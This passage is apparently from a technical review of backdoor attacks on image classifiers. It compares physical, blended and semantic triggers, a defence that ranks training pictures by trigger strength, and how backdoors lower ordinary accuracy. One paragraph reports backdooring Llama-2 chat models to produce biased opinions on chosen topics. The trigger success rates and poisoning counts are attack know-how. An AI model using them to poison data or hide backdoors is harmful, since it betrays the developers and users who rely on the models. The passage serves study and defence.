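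$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Suppose a network trained with 250 poisoned pictures has an average margin of 1.00 on other poisoned pictures, and one trained with 251 has an average of 1.02. The strength at 250 is then 0.02. For a weak feature such as "contains sky", one more example might raise the margin by only 0.001.

To measure strength directly, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. By chance, the halves contained different numbers of poisoned pictures, usually about 230 to 270. For each picture, the researchers took the models that hadn't trained on it and grouped them by the number of poisoned pictures in their training data.

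The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of poisoned training pictures, while the margin on clean pictures didn't change. Each extra poisoned picture therefore strengthened the models' response to the red square in pictures they hadn't seen. This is further evidence that the models learned a shortcut.

Khaddaj and colleagues did not test blended or semantic triggers. A blended pattern should also be a strong feature, which would fit how quickly networks learn it. Racing stripes, a semantic trigger, vary from picture to picture, so the network probably learns less about other striped images from each added example.

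### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers. Outlier detection works well in classical statistics when researchers know roughly how clean data are distributed, for example along a bell curve, but no comparable description exists for natural images. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a detector can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature.

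They demonstrated this on ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats, leaving the correct labels unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures of other classes then shifted the model's predictions towards "cat". A dataset in which some cats happen to wear hats could have the same effect without an attacker. If the two datasets were identical, any detector would have to treat them the same way. The pasted hats weren't fully realistic, although Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that better editing could fix this.

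Their second demonstration needed no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture of something else can make a model return "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes models more likely to return "deer". The tennis ball example shows that ordinary training can produce a feature that an attacker could use like a trigger, though it is debatable whether this counts as a backdoor, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball.

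In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors, which they attribute mainly to the composition of the datasets. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.8% of test pictures to a single class. Finding a trigger that works therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned the training data.

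The argument leaves room for detection that relies on assumptions about the data. A reviewer who notices a horse labelled "bird", for example, is assuming something about what horses look like. The hats are harder to object to because the labels are correct, and whether "wears a hat, so cat" is a harmful shortcut depends on what the developer wants the classifier to do.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

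Every detector needs some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues choose one that they can link to the success of the attack. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. The target-class margin on triggered pictures should be low without poisoned training pictures and high after a successful attack. If it rises from −6 to 4 as 500 poisoned pictures are added, for example, the trigger's average strength is the rise per picture, 10/500 = 0.02, so its strength must reach at least 0.02 at some point.

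To find the trigger without knowing what it looks like, the researchers estimate how much each training picture affects the network's prediction for every other picture. They then search for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another and give a high score to pictures that often appear in these groups. In most tests, they removed the highest-scoring 10% and retrained the network.

The defence was tested on eight attacks on CIFAR-10 that used small patches as triggers. It cut the attack success rate from 50–99% to 0.8–2.3% in the four dirty-label attacks, and from 16–59% to 0.8–3.6% in the four clean-label attacks. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each experiment involved training 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

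One of the dirty-label attacks, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned, violated the assumption at first. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, enough for the network to have fully learned the trigger. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. The strength estimates ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training each model on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned pictures, raised this to 99%. A successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned pictures, but a defender may measure its strength at a different number.

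A weak semantic trigger could break the assumption in a different way. Suppose 500 mislabelled pictures of purple cars raise the average margin for "bird" from −4 to 1, an average strength of 0.01. The same dataset might contain 500 pictures of an unusual dog breed that raise the margin for "dog" from −3 to 7, an average strength of 0.02. The search would rank the dog pictures higher, and the developer might remove those and leave the purple cars in the data.

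Conflicting labels would make the trigger weaker still. The support of "purple car" includes every purple car, whatever its label. Suppose 20 are labelled "bird" and 10 "car", and each one pushes predictions for the others towards its own label by the same amount. Most of these effects cancel, and the average strength is about a twelfth of what it would be if all 30 had the same label. Because the search is over groups of pictures rather than named features, it might still find the 20 mislabelled cars, but only if they reinforce one another strongly enough.

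Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to flag the trigger first. This is reasonable if the attacker can add any pattern to any picture, but less convincing if the attacker needs a real object to work in front of a camera and can try more than once. That attacker could use a purple car that the network classifies as a bird half the time, but would have no use for a stronger link between an unusual dog breed and the label "dog".

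## Why semantic triggers are often harder to learn

A large network can probably learn most semantic triggers, but some real objects still work poorly as triggers. Researchers have suggested four reasons. An object looks different in every photograph because its size, angle and lighting change. It has to outweigh the features of the real class, which mostly remain visible. It may lie in a part of the picture that has little effect on the network's output. It may also appear in clean pictures with correct labels, which train the network to predict the true class even when the object is present.

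### Seven objects on ten faces

In their 2020 study of physical triggers, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, against various backgrounds. They took 535 clean pictures and 2,670 with one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary outline tattoo, a temporary filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

They used 80% of the clean pictures for training and added mislabelled photographs of one object until these made up 25% of the training set. They took three face-recognition networks pretrained on large collections of faces, replaced the last layer with one for the ten volunteers, and retrained only the final layers. Each volunteer served as the target in turn, and the table gives the average attack success rates.

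| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Six of the seven objects exceeded 90% attack success on VGG16 and ResNet50. On VGG16, their success rose quickly with the poisoning rate and then levelled off at 98% or more. The earrings reached only 80%, even with 40% of the training set poisoned.

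The sunglasses and bandana also kept working when the researchers blurred, compressed or added noise to the test images, even when these changes made the network worse at recognising clean faces. In stills from videos filmed in a new setting, the bandana succeeded 95% of the time. In a smaller test on nine kinds of everyday object, such as mugs and laptops, the trigger was a yellow smiley sticker, which succeeded more than 90% of the time once the poisoning rate reached 10%.

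These results show that networks can learn a real object as a trigger almost perfectly, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The volunteers in the test pictures also appeared in the poisoned training pictures, and each object stayed in roughly the same place on the face.

### Objects away from the face

Wenger and colleagues used class activation maps to find which parts of a picture most affected the output of a model trained with the earring trigger. These were mainly facial features, whether or not the person wore earrings. Size doesn't explain why the earrings failed, because the tattoos were about as small.

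They then digitally moved the earrings around the picture and trained new models for each position. The attack became less successful as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. In another test, they compared three objects in the middle of the face with the same objects off it, moving the sunglasses and bandana to the neck.

| Object | VGG16, on face | VGG16, off face | ResNet50, on face | ResNet50, off face | DenseNet, on face | DenseNet, off face |
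|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 98% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 99% | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 73% | 95% | 100% |

On VGG16 and ResNet50, every object did worse as a trigger when it was not on the face, by 11 to 40 percentage points. The earrings worked almost perfectly in the middle of the face, so their appearance wasn't the problem. This cause has the clearest evidence of the four, because the researchers moved the same object to different locations.

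The DenseNet results fit less well, since the attack with sunglasses on the neck succeeded every time. But models trained with off-face triggers also misclassified more clean pictures, often as the target person. Wenger and colleagues suggest that these models linked incidental facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target. If so, some triggered pictures would count as successes even if the model ignored the trigger. DenseNet with the off-face earrings misclassified 37% of clean pictures, so its 86% success rate may be weak evidence that the model learned the earrings.

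How much location matters probably also depends on the pretraining. These networks had learned to tell faces apart, and only their final layers could change. A network trained from scratch might learn an earring trigger more easily.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, also found earrings to be a weak trigger, using ten other volunteers. Their attack makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures of the target person, and the real object appears only at test time. In two wearer-target pairs, earrings succeeded 10.8% and 1.6% of the time, while a fake beard succeeded 71.1% and 97.8% of the time. A facial sticker failed completely for one pair but succeeded 65.1% of the time for the other, so an object's location can't fully explain how well it works.

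### Competition with the real class

Some of this variation may depend on how much of the wearer's face the object hides. Dao and colleagues compared two people with the same target. When they wore the trigger, a clean network had trouble recognising the first person, with an average loss of 0.69 (a probability of about 50% for the correct name), but easily recognised the second, with a loss of 0.004 (about 99.6%). The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time for the first person and 86.8% for the second. These results are consistent with competition between the trigger and the face, but they come from only two people.

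The same study found a much larger difference between faces and animals. With the same limit on the changes to each picture and 10% of the target class altered, sunglasses succeeded 97.8% to 100% of the time for five pairs of people, while a tennis ball beside a cat succeeded only 10.3% to 36.3% of the time, depending on the target animal. Dao and colleagues point out that sunglasses cover the eyes and nose, whereas a ball is a minor feature that leaves the cat visible. But the ball also varied more in size and position, and the two tasks used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

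Blending a pattern into an image also weakens the original object, which helps the model learn the trigger. A semantic trigger, such as a pencil on a table, leaves the original object almost unchanged.

Competition can also come from the surroundings. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They report that an earlier attack with a natural object as its trigger succeeded 73.7% of the time, while another with an artificial pattern exceeded 90%. They attribute the low success of natural triggers to a weaker signal. But the two attacks also differed in other ways, and making the false labels fit better with their surroundings improved success by 15.55% in their own method, which still used an ordinary object. Much of the earlier attack's difficulty may therefore have come from labels that made no sense in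 context, such as a patch of "road" where a car should be.

### Variation in size, angle and light

If a digital trigger is identical in every picture, a network may learn a rule too narrow to work with a real object. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that moving a fixed trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut its success from 100% to below 50%. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reported that changing the trigger's appearance can also weaken the attack.

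Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a later version of the 2024 study, tested how much this matters for real objects. They pasted a digital copy of the object onto the mislabelled training pictures for one set of models and used mislabelled photographs of the real object for another. They then tested both sets of models on photographs of the real object. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisoned pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set.

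| Trigger | Layers retrained | Success, pasted copy in training | Success, real object in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last only | 72.7% | 99.3% |
| Sunglasses | All | 17.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | Last only | 85.7% | 99.7% |
| Fake beard | All | 59.5% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Last only | 72.6% | 89.9% |
| Tennis ball | All | 26.6% | 73.0% |
| Phone | Last only | 35.0% | 77.9% |
| Phone | All | 1.2% | 56.4% |

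Training on the real object worked better in every case. The gap was widest when the whole network could change, probably because it could then learn to detect the exact pasted copy instead of relying on pretrained features, some of which presumably responded to sunglasses in general. This would also explain why Wenger and colleagues, who retrained only the final layers, had more success with pasted sunglasses and bandanas, though they also tried much higher poisoning rates. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated their backdoors about as well as the pasted versions did.

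On faces, where an accessory always sits in about the same place, around 30 real photographs were enough for near-perfect success. So variation is not much of an obstacle if the training pictures cover it. The ball and the phone could appear anywhere beside the cat and at any size, and Dao and colleagues argue that so few photographs can't cover all the possibilities. *DETOUR* (2026) supports this argument. An object detector trained on a mug shown from many angles, at many sizes and positions, responded to the mug wherever it appeared in the picture.

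A trigger varies even more when it is a whole category of objects, like the jeans and wheels that Wenger and colleagues found in public datasets. Attacks using jeans succeeded 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of network, well below the rates for most objects in the face study. A set of ten classes with 250 clean pictures each would need 625 poisoned pictures to reach the 20% poisoning rate they used, several times as many as in the face study. The lower success rates suggest that a category is harder to learn than a single object, although these photographs were also more cluttered.

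### Correctly labelled pictures of the object

Correctly labelled pictures of the trigger can either help or hinder the attacker, depending on which class they belong to.

Dao and colleagues tested the simplest attack without false labels. They added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses, so that the network might link sunglasses with that person, and checked whether it classified somebody else in sunglasses as the target. For four of the five pairs of people, it never did, whether the added photographs made up 5% or 10% of the target's pictures. The network could presumably recognise the target by face without relying on the sunglasses, as with the digital patches that Turner and colleagues added to correctly labelled pictures.

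For the fifth pair, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with the lower dose and 81.5% with the higher one. Even with no added pictures of sunglasses, the network made the same mistake 26.2% of the time. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target person's ordinary eyeglasses looked similar to the sunglasses. When they removed the training pictures that most resembled the trigger, the success rate fell sharply. The clean data already contained a weak version of the backdoor, and the added photographs strengthened it.

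Correctly labelled pictures in other classes should have the opposite effect, but the evidence is less direct. In the 2020 face study, three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, yet the sunglasses trigger still worked 100% of the time on VGG16. Those photographs did narrow the range of glasses that activated the backdoor. Eyeglasses and sunglasses are different enough for a network to separate, so the study didn't test what happens when the same object appears under two labels.

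Backdoors in federated learning fade faster when other participants have similar pictures, which is closer to such a test. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would add known numbers of correctly labelled photographs of the trigger itself and measure how many poisoned ones the attacker then needs.

### Memorisation or features?

Dao and colleagues argue in the 2024 version that digital backdoors rely on memorisation, while their physical backdoors work because the altered pictures contain features of the object and the person wearing it.

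They have some evidence for the second half of this claim. When they amplified the faint changes to the training pictures, they could see the shapes of the sunglasses and the beard. They also took altered pictures of one person, relabelled them as the person who would wear the trigger, and removed all real photographs of the wearer from the training set. A network trained from scratch on this data recognised the wearer in 75% of their real photographs and didn't mistake any of 200 celebrities for the wearer. The changes were stronger than usual in this test, but they clearly contained general information about the wearer's face.

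The first half of the claim is weaker. Dao and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean learning a fixed pattern as a shortcut, not memorising individual training pictures. More accurately, an unchanging digital trigger tends to produce a narrow shortcut, while a real object requires a broader one.

The 2026 version also attributes the limits of poisoning with mislabelled photographs of real objects to memorisation, so the proposed difference is no longer between digital and physical triggers. Its results suggest that the networks learned much more than the individual photographs. The photographs used for poisoning were only a small part of the test set, which had an average of about 140 photographs of each volunteer with each accessory. If the network had only memorised the 30 poisoned photographs of sunglasses, the attack would have succeeded on about 21% of the test photographs instead of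 99.5%. For the phone, with about 470 test photographs, it would have succeeded on about 6% instead of 56.4%.

When all layers were retrained, the best version of the clean-label attack did only slightly better than mislabelled photographs for the two animal triggers, with 61.5% against 56.4% for the phone and 75.3% against 73.0% for the tennis ball. Each attack was run three times and results varied by several points between runs, so the tennis ball difference could easily be chance. Two other versions of the clean-label attack reached only 32.2% and 2.2% for the phone. These results are weak evidence that the two attacks work by different mechanisms.

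Wenger and colleagues compared how strongly each neuron responded to clean pictures and to pictures with a physical trigger. They used a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of responses match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the six objects that worked as triggers, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer, which still processes the picture by region, and from 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer, which is closer to the output. Their explanation is that real objects may resemble things the network already represents in clean pictures, whereas digital patterns don't.

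However, some overlap is expected whenever the same faces remain visible, and they report no matching correlations for a digital trigger. The overlap also didn't prevent learning. Dot stickers, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.68 in the two layers, still succeeded 100% of the time on VGG16, as did the sunglasses, which had the lowest correlations, 0.60 and 0.33.

### Comparing rates with counts

A poisoning rate of 25% for a physical trigger seems enormous next to the 0.02% in the blended face-recognition attack of 2017. But the physical study had far fewer clean pictures. Training on 80% of 535 clean pictures leaves 428. If $m$ is the number of poisoned pictures, a rate of 25% means

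$$\frac{m}{428+m}=0.25,\qquad m=\frac{0.25\times 428}{0.75}\approx 143$$

The smallest blended attack in the main 2017 experiment used 115 poisoned pictures among about 600,000. The poisoning rate in the physical study is more than 1,000 times higher, but the number of poisoned pictures differs by only about 24%. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that physical triggers need vastly more poisoned pictures.

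The similar counts also don't show that the two kinds of trigger are equally easy to learn. Wenger and colleagues used pretrained networks and ten classes, while the blended attack used a network trained from scratch with 1,283 classes and had to meet a stricter definition of success. On a pretrained network, the two blended patterns from 2017 needed 11 and 1,154 pictures. The physical study's 143 falls between them, so the choice of pattern can matter more than whether the trigger is blended or physical.

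Further tests suggest that having many classes doesn't seriously hinder the best physical triggers. Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and chose one of the public figures as the target. They poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' pictures, so the poisoned pictures were a smaller share of the whole set. The sunglasses still reached 100% and the bandana 98%, but the dots fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. With up to 500 people in the dataset, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

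Dao and colleagues' result is an even stronger reason not to treat 25% as a minimum. Their 30 mislabelled photographs of sunglasses made up 0.29% of a training set with 100 people, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. All the photographs showed the same wearer, though, and the attack only had to work for that person. The network could learn "this person in sunglasses" instead of "anyone in sunglasses", which is probably easier.

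### Blended and semantic triggers on the same data

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* offers a fairer comparison because it tests blended patterns and inserted objects with the same datasets, networks and poisoning rates. With ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, the results on edited pictures differed only slightly. The table gives the corresponding results for another network, VGG19-BN.

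| Dataset | Blended pattern | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 98.7% | 97.2% (red flower) | 92.2% (harness) |
| Food | 94.8% | 97.2% (nuts) | 94.1% (strawberry) |

Averaged across both networks and all four objects, the inserted objects scored about two percentage points lower than the blended pattern. The objects did better in an object-detection task, where the backdoor made the detector label everything an aeroplane. With 10% of the training set poisoned, a beach ball reached 84.8% and a lemon 81.5%, against 77.7% for the blended pattern. An object that varies from picture to picture is therefore not necessarily hard to learn if the attacker can supply enough examples. However, the attacker used a generative model to make those examples, so the results may not carry over to a trigger that depends on a few existing photographs.

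A face-verification experiment compared the two methods using the same green glasses. The network had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, and the attacker poisoned 1% of about 500,000 training pictures. On edited test pictures, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time with blended glasses and 91.1% with glasses drawn in by a generative model. When participants wore real green glasses, the blended method succeeded 63.3% of the time and the generative method 80.5%. The two methods were about equally easy to learn in digital form, but training on the generative model's more varied and realistic glasses worked better for real ones.

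The gap may be more important than it looks, because two other attacks in the same experiment scored between 47% and 50%, which could be close to the score of a trigger with no effect in this task. If so, the blended backdoor barely responded to the real glasses. The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes a similar trade-off, in which making a blended trigger harder to see often makes it less likely to survive physical changes to the picture.

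In language models, a semantic trigger can be more effective than specific trigger words. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 chat models, released in 2023, to express biased opinions about chosen topics. The trigger was either the topic itself or specific words added to the prompt. Another model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the unmodified model scored 0.13. Backdoors meant to produce negative answers averaged 0.17 to 0.22 with trigger words and 0.21 to 0.48 with topics. Neither kind of trigger made answers much more positive. The highest topic scores came from a method that used training text written by GPT-4, a more capable model, and the simplest topic-based method did no better than trigger words. A chat model can also recognise a topic such as abortion before it is backdoored, so it has little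 of the difficulty that an image classifier has in learning what all racing stripes have in common.

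## What each trigger costs in ordinary accuracy

A backdoor can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures in two ways. The first is interference, where the mislabelled training pictures make the network worse at recognising pictures that don't contain the trigger. The second is label conflict, where the backdoor makes the network misclassify ordinary pictures that naturally contain the trigger. A semantic trigger can cause both, but a blended trigger can cause only interference because no ordinary picture contains its pattern.

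### Interference from blended triggers

Chen and colleagues tested their face-recognition networks on 12,830 clean pictures, ten of each person. The unpoisoned network was 97.83% accurate. The table gives the clean accuracy of the networks they trained with blended triggers.

| Pattern | Training ratio | 115 poisoned pictures | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 97.26% | 97.19% | 97.13% | 95.59% |
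| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 97.73% | 97.62% | 97.61% | 97.22% |
| Random | 0.1 | 97.81% | 97.59% | 97.49% | 96.91% |
| Random | 0.2 | 97.82% | 97.90% | 97.73% | 97.72% |

Some of these differences are probably chance. When Chen and colleagues poisoned the data with only five copies of a single photograph, accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85% over ten experiments. Five pictures are unlikely to have harmed a network trained on so many, so a difference of about a third of a point means little. By that standard, the random pattern at a ratio of 0.2 did not reduce accuracy, even with 1,154 poisoned pictures. With the same number, Hello Kitty at 0.02 lowered accuracy by 2.24 points, or about 287 of the test pictures. The drop was 0.61 points for Hello Kitty at 0.05 and 0.92 points for the random pattern at 0.1.

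For both patterns and at every dose, the fainter version gave lower accuracy, though in one case by only 0.01 points. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason, inferred from their figures, is that a very faint trigger turns the poisoned pictures into label noise, meaning pictures with wrong labels and nothing to explain them. A network that detects the pattern can use it to fit the false label without changing how it treats faces. But at a ratio of 0.02, the picture is still 98% somebody else's face, so if the network misses the pattern, it can fit the label only by treating that person's features as evidence for the target person.

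The size of the loss fits this explanation. The target person appears in only ten test pictures, less than 0.1% of the total, so nearly all of the 287 lost pictures must show other people. The attacker mislabelled 1,154 randomly chosen faces, roughly one for each person in the dataset, which would spread the damage widely. The network may still have ranked the right name first for some of the lost pictures, because Chen and colleagues accepted an answer only if its probability was above 0.85.

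Label noise may not explain all of the loss, however. The network trained on 1,154 pictures at 0.02 responded to a stronger pattern almost every time, so it had learned the trigger. A network sensitive enough to detect a 2% blend may also respond to clean faces whose shading resembles the pattern. Training on the same faces with the same false labels but no pattern would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, label noise alone could explain the loss.

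Glasses triggers did not measurably reduce clean accuracy. It stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% whether Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses on opaquely or blended them in at a ratio of 0.2. Clean accuracy also held steady when they used photographs of real glasses, and in every attack on the network with pretrained layers.

Much higher poisoning rates reduce clean accuracy more, partly because an attacker who alters existing pictures leaves fewer correct ones in the training set. In experiments by Li and colleagues, clean accuracy was 15 points lower when half of the CIFAR-10 pictures contained blended noise than when a tenth did.

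The harm can also be concentrated in one class. Wu and colleagues tested networks poisoned with the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues on a sample of clean CIFAR-10 training pictures. The network classified 99% of the sample correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. They attribute the difference to a poorer fit to the clean data in general. But each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at the 10% rate the attack may have altered every training picture of the target class. Turner and colleagues had already found that a network trained this way misclassifies ordinary pictures of that class. The confusion matrix in Wu and colleagues' toolkit is therefore a useful addition to the single accuracy figure, because it counts how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others.

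A developer may not notice even a two-point loss in accuracy, because measuring it requires an unpoisoned network for comparison. Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on clean CIFAR-10 and got accuracies from 92.1% to 96.6%. That 4.5-point range is larger than the accuracy loss from most of the blended triggers above.

### The label conflict

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the conflict using sets. Let $X$ be the set of ordinary inputs and $X^*$ the set of inputs that contain the trigger. These sets overlap when the trigger is semantic. A backdoored model has to return the attacker's label for inputs in $X^*$ and the correct label for all other inputs in $X$.

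When an ordinary picture also contains the trigger, as a purple car does, its correct label (car) conflicts with the attacker's label (bird), and no training method can satisfy both. Under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, a model that calls every purple car a bird has not failed at its main task, because that task excludes triggered inputs. But anyone who measures accuracy on all ordinary pictures will still count each purple car as a mistake.

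The size of the loss depends on three quantities:

- $a$ is the network's accuracy without the backdoor.
- $q$ is the share of ordinary test pictures that contain the trigger.
- $s$ is the attack success rate on those pictures.

Without the backdoor, correctly classified pictures with the trigger make up a share $aq$ of the test set. The backdoor sends a fraction $s$ of them to the target class, which leaves $aq(1-s)$. The loss in accuracy is the difference:

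$$aq-aq(1-s)=a\,q\,s$$

Suppose a network's accuracy is 95% without the backdoor, 2% of ordinary pictures contain the trigger, and the backdoor works on 90% of those. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, 200 contain the trigger. The network would have classified 190 of them correctly, but the backdoor makes it misclassify 171 of those. Overall accuracy falls by about 1.7 percentage points, from 95% to about 93.3%.

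The loss is proportional to how common the trigger is:

| Share of ordinary pictures with the trigger | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 points |
| 1 in 50 | 1.7 points |
| 1 in 5 | 17.1 points |

A natural trigger could appear in one in 240 ordinary pictures without lowering accuracy by more than about 0.35 percentage points, which seems to be how much accuracy varied by chance between Chen and colleagues' training runs.

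The formula assumes that none of the pictures with the trigger belong to the target class, because the backdoor does no harm to those that do. It also assumes that the network without the backdoor is as accurate on pictures with the trigger as on the rest, which may be false for an object like sunglasses that hides part of a face. The success rate has to be measured on pictures like those met in ordinary use, because real objects often work less well as triggers than objects edited into a picture. The formula leaves out interference, so any accuracy lost to it has to be added.

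The formula also assumes that the backdoor is equally likely to succeed on pictures the network would have got right and on those it would have got wrong. This assumption matters little when accuracy and success are both high. In the example, 180 of the 200 pictures go to the target class. If these include all ten that the network would have got wrong, it loses 170 correct answers, and if they include none of them, it loses 180. The loss is therefore between 1.7 and 1.8 points.

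### Test sets that leave out the trigger

If the test set contains no pictures with the trigger, $q$ is zero and so is the measured loss, however common the trigger is where the network will be used. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give an example from text, a network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that made it classify any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. The backdoor worked 98% of the time, but accuracy on 5,000 test reviews fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%, which they explain by the small number of those reviews that contained the name. Some of these were scathing reviews of other people's films that mentioned Wood as an example of bad directing, and the backdoored network classified them as positive.

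Many studies of physical triggers use a test set with no triggers. In their 2020 face study, Wenger and colleagues took the clean photographs without any of the seven trigger objects and used a fifth of them, about 107, as the clean test set. The table gives clean accuracy at a poisoning rate of 25%, averaged over the ten possible target people.

| Object used as trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
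|---|---|---|---|
| None (no backdoor) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Dot stickers | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| White tape | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Bandana | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Earrings | 92% | 89% | 63% |

The dots and tattoos lower clean accuracy by 7 to 10 points on two of the three networks. Wenger and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for most objects on the third network, VGG16.

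No clean test photograph showed the trigger, so these losses must come from interference, not label conflict. Poisoned photographs also made up a far larger share of the training data than in the blended experiments. For each volunteer, the training set had about 43 correctly labelled photographs and about 14 with the trigger, nearly all labelled as someone else. In the larger test with 65 public figures, where the poisoned share was smaller, VGG16 kept an accuracy of 100% with the sunglasses as the trigger and 99% with the dots.

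The earrings lowered accuracy the most on every network, and on VGG16 it fell to 75% when the poisoning rate rose to 40%. The reason seems to be their location. VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 100% when the earrings, bandana or sunglasses were placed in the middle of the face, but 91%, 93% and 90% respectively when they were placed off it. The faint Hello Kitty pattern had a similar effect. If the network has trouble using the trigger, the poisoned photographs act mostly as label noise.

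The jeans backdoor that Wenger and colleagues trained on Open Images had a success rate of 75% and a clean accuracy of 77%, again measured on pictures without jeans. If one in ten pictures showed jeans when the network was in use, label conflict would lower accuracy by 0.77 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.058, to about 71%. The published 77% is therefore too high for places where jeans are common, such as a street.

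Evaluators should measure accuracy on the pictures that contain the trigger object as well as overall. In the worked example, overall accuracy falls by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the 200 pictures with the trigger falls from 95% to 9.5%. A sample of 20 such pictures would be enough to show a drop that large, because the network would get about two right instead of 19.

It is hard to know which subgroup to test. A developer who does not know the trigger would need labels for many objects and features, like those in Open Images. Accuracy can also be low in a subgroup without a backdoor, since people in sunglasses, for example, are hard to recognise. The pattern of errors helps distinguish the two cases, because ordinary errors are usually spread across several classes, while nearly all the errors caused by a backdoor fall into one.

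### Accidental activation

Each picture that the network misclassifies because of label conflict is also an accidental activation. Suppose a camera at an office door records 1,000 faces a day, 2% of them in the kind of sunglasses the attacker chose as the trigger. With an attack success rate of 90%, the system would identify 18 people a day as the same employee. This would be a small loss of accuracy in testing, but people in the building would soon notice the errors.

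Dao and colleagues argue that physical triggers that work for everyone are of little use to an attacker, because an innocent wearer could set off the backdoor and report it. They designed their own attack to work for only one person. This reduces $q$ in the formula from the share of pictures that show anybody with the object to the share that show that person with it.

The restriction didn't hold reliably. Dao and colleagues took 8,104 additional photographs to test for accidental activation, and found that other people wearing the trigger, or other objects, could also make the network return the target class. They call this a key limitation of the attack, and tried to reduce it by changing how they made the poisoned pictures. The standard measure, clean accuracy, didn't reveal the problem because it stayed above 99% throughout their face experiments.

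The network sometimes made such errors even without poisoned training data, mistaking one volunteer in sunglasses for another. A count of accidental activations should therefore be compared with the same count from an unpoisoned network, to avoid blaming the attack for errors that occur without it.

Chen and colleagues saw no accidental activations when they tried a few other pairs of glasses. Dao and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to what would happen in front of a camera, because they used a large set of real photographs.

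### Rarity against supply

A rare feature keeps both costs low, but it also supplies few examples to an attacker who relies on pictures already in the dataset. Suppose the training set has $N$ pictures and the attacker needs $m$ with the feature. The feature must then appear in at least a share $m/N$ of the data. If it is equally common in ordinary use, the cost in accuracy is at least

$$a\,s\,\frac{m}{N}$$

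The size of the dataset is therefore very important, because in a large one a feature can be rare and still have plenty of examples. The 2020 face study used about 143 poisoned photographs at its standard rate. If an attacker needed 143 natural examples in a dataset of 2,000 pictures, the feature would have to appear in about 7% of them. Under the same assumptions about accuracy and success rate as before, the backdoor would lower ordinary accuracy by about 6 points. In a dataset of 600,000, 143 examples are only 0.02% of the pictures, and the drop is about 0.02 points. The calculation doesn't show whether 143 examples would be enough to plant the backdoor among so many clean pictures.

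The evidence for the different parts of this trade-off is uneven:

| Relationship | Basis |
|---|---|
| More poisoned pictures usually give a higher success rate | Measured for blended patterns and real objects |
| Faint or badly placed triggers lower accuracy on pictures without the trigger | Measured, but the role of label noise is inferred |
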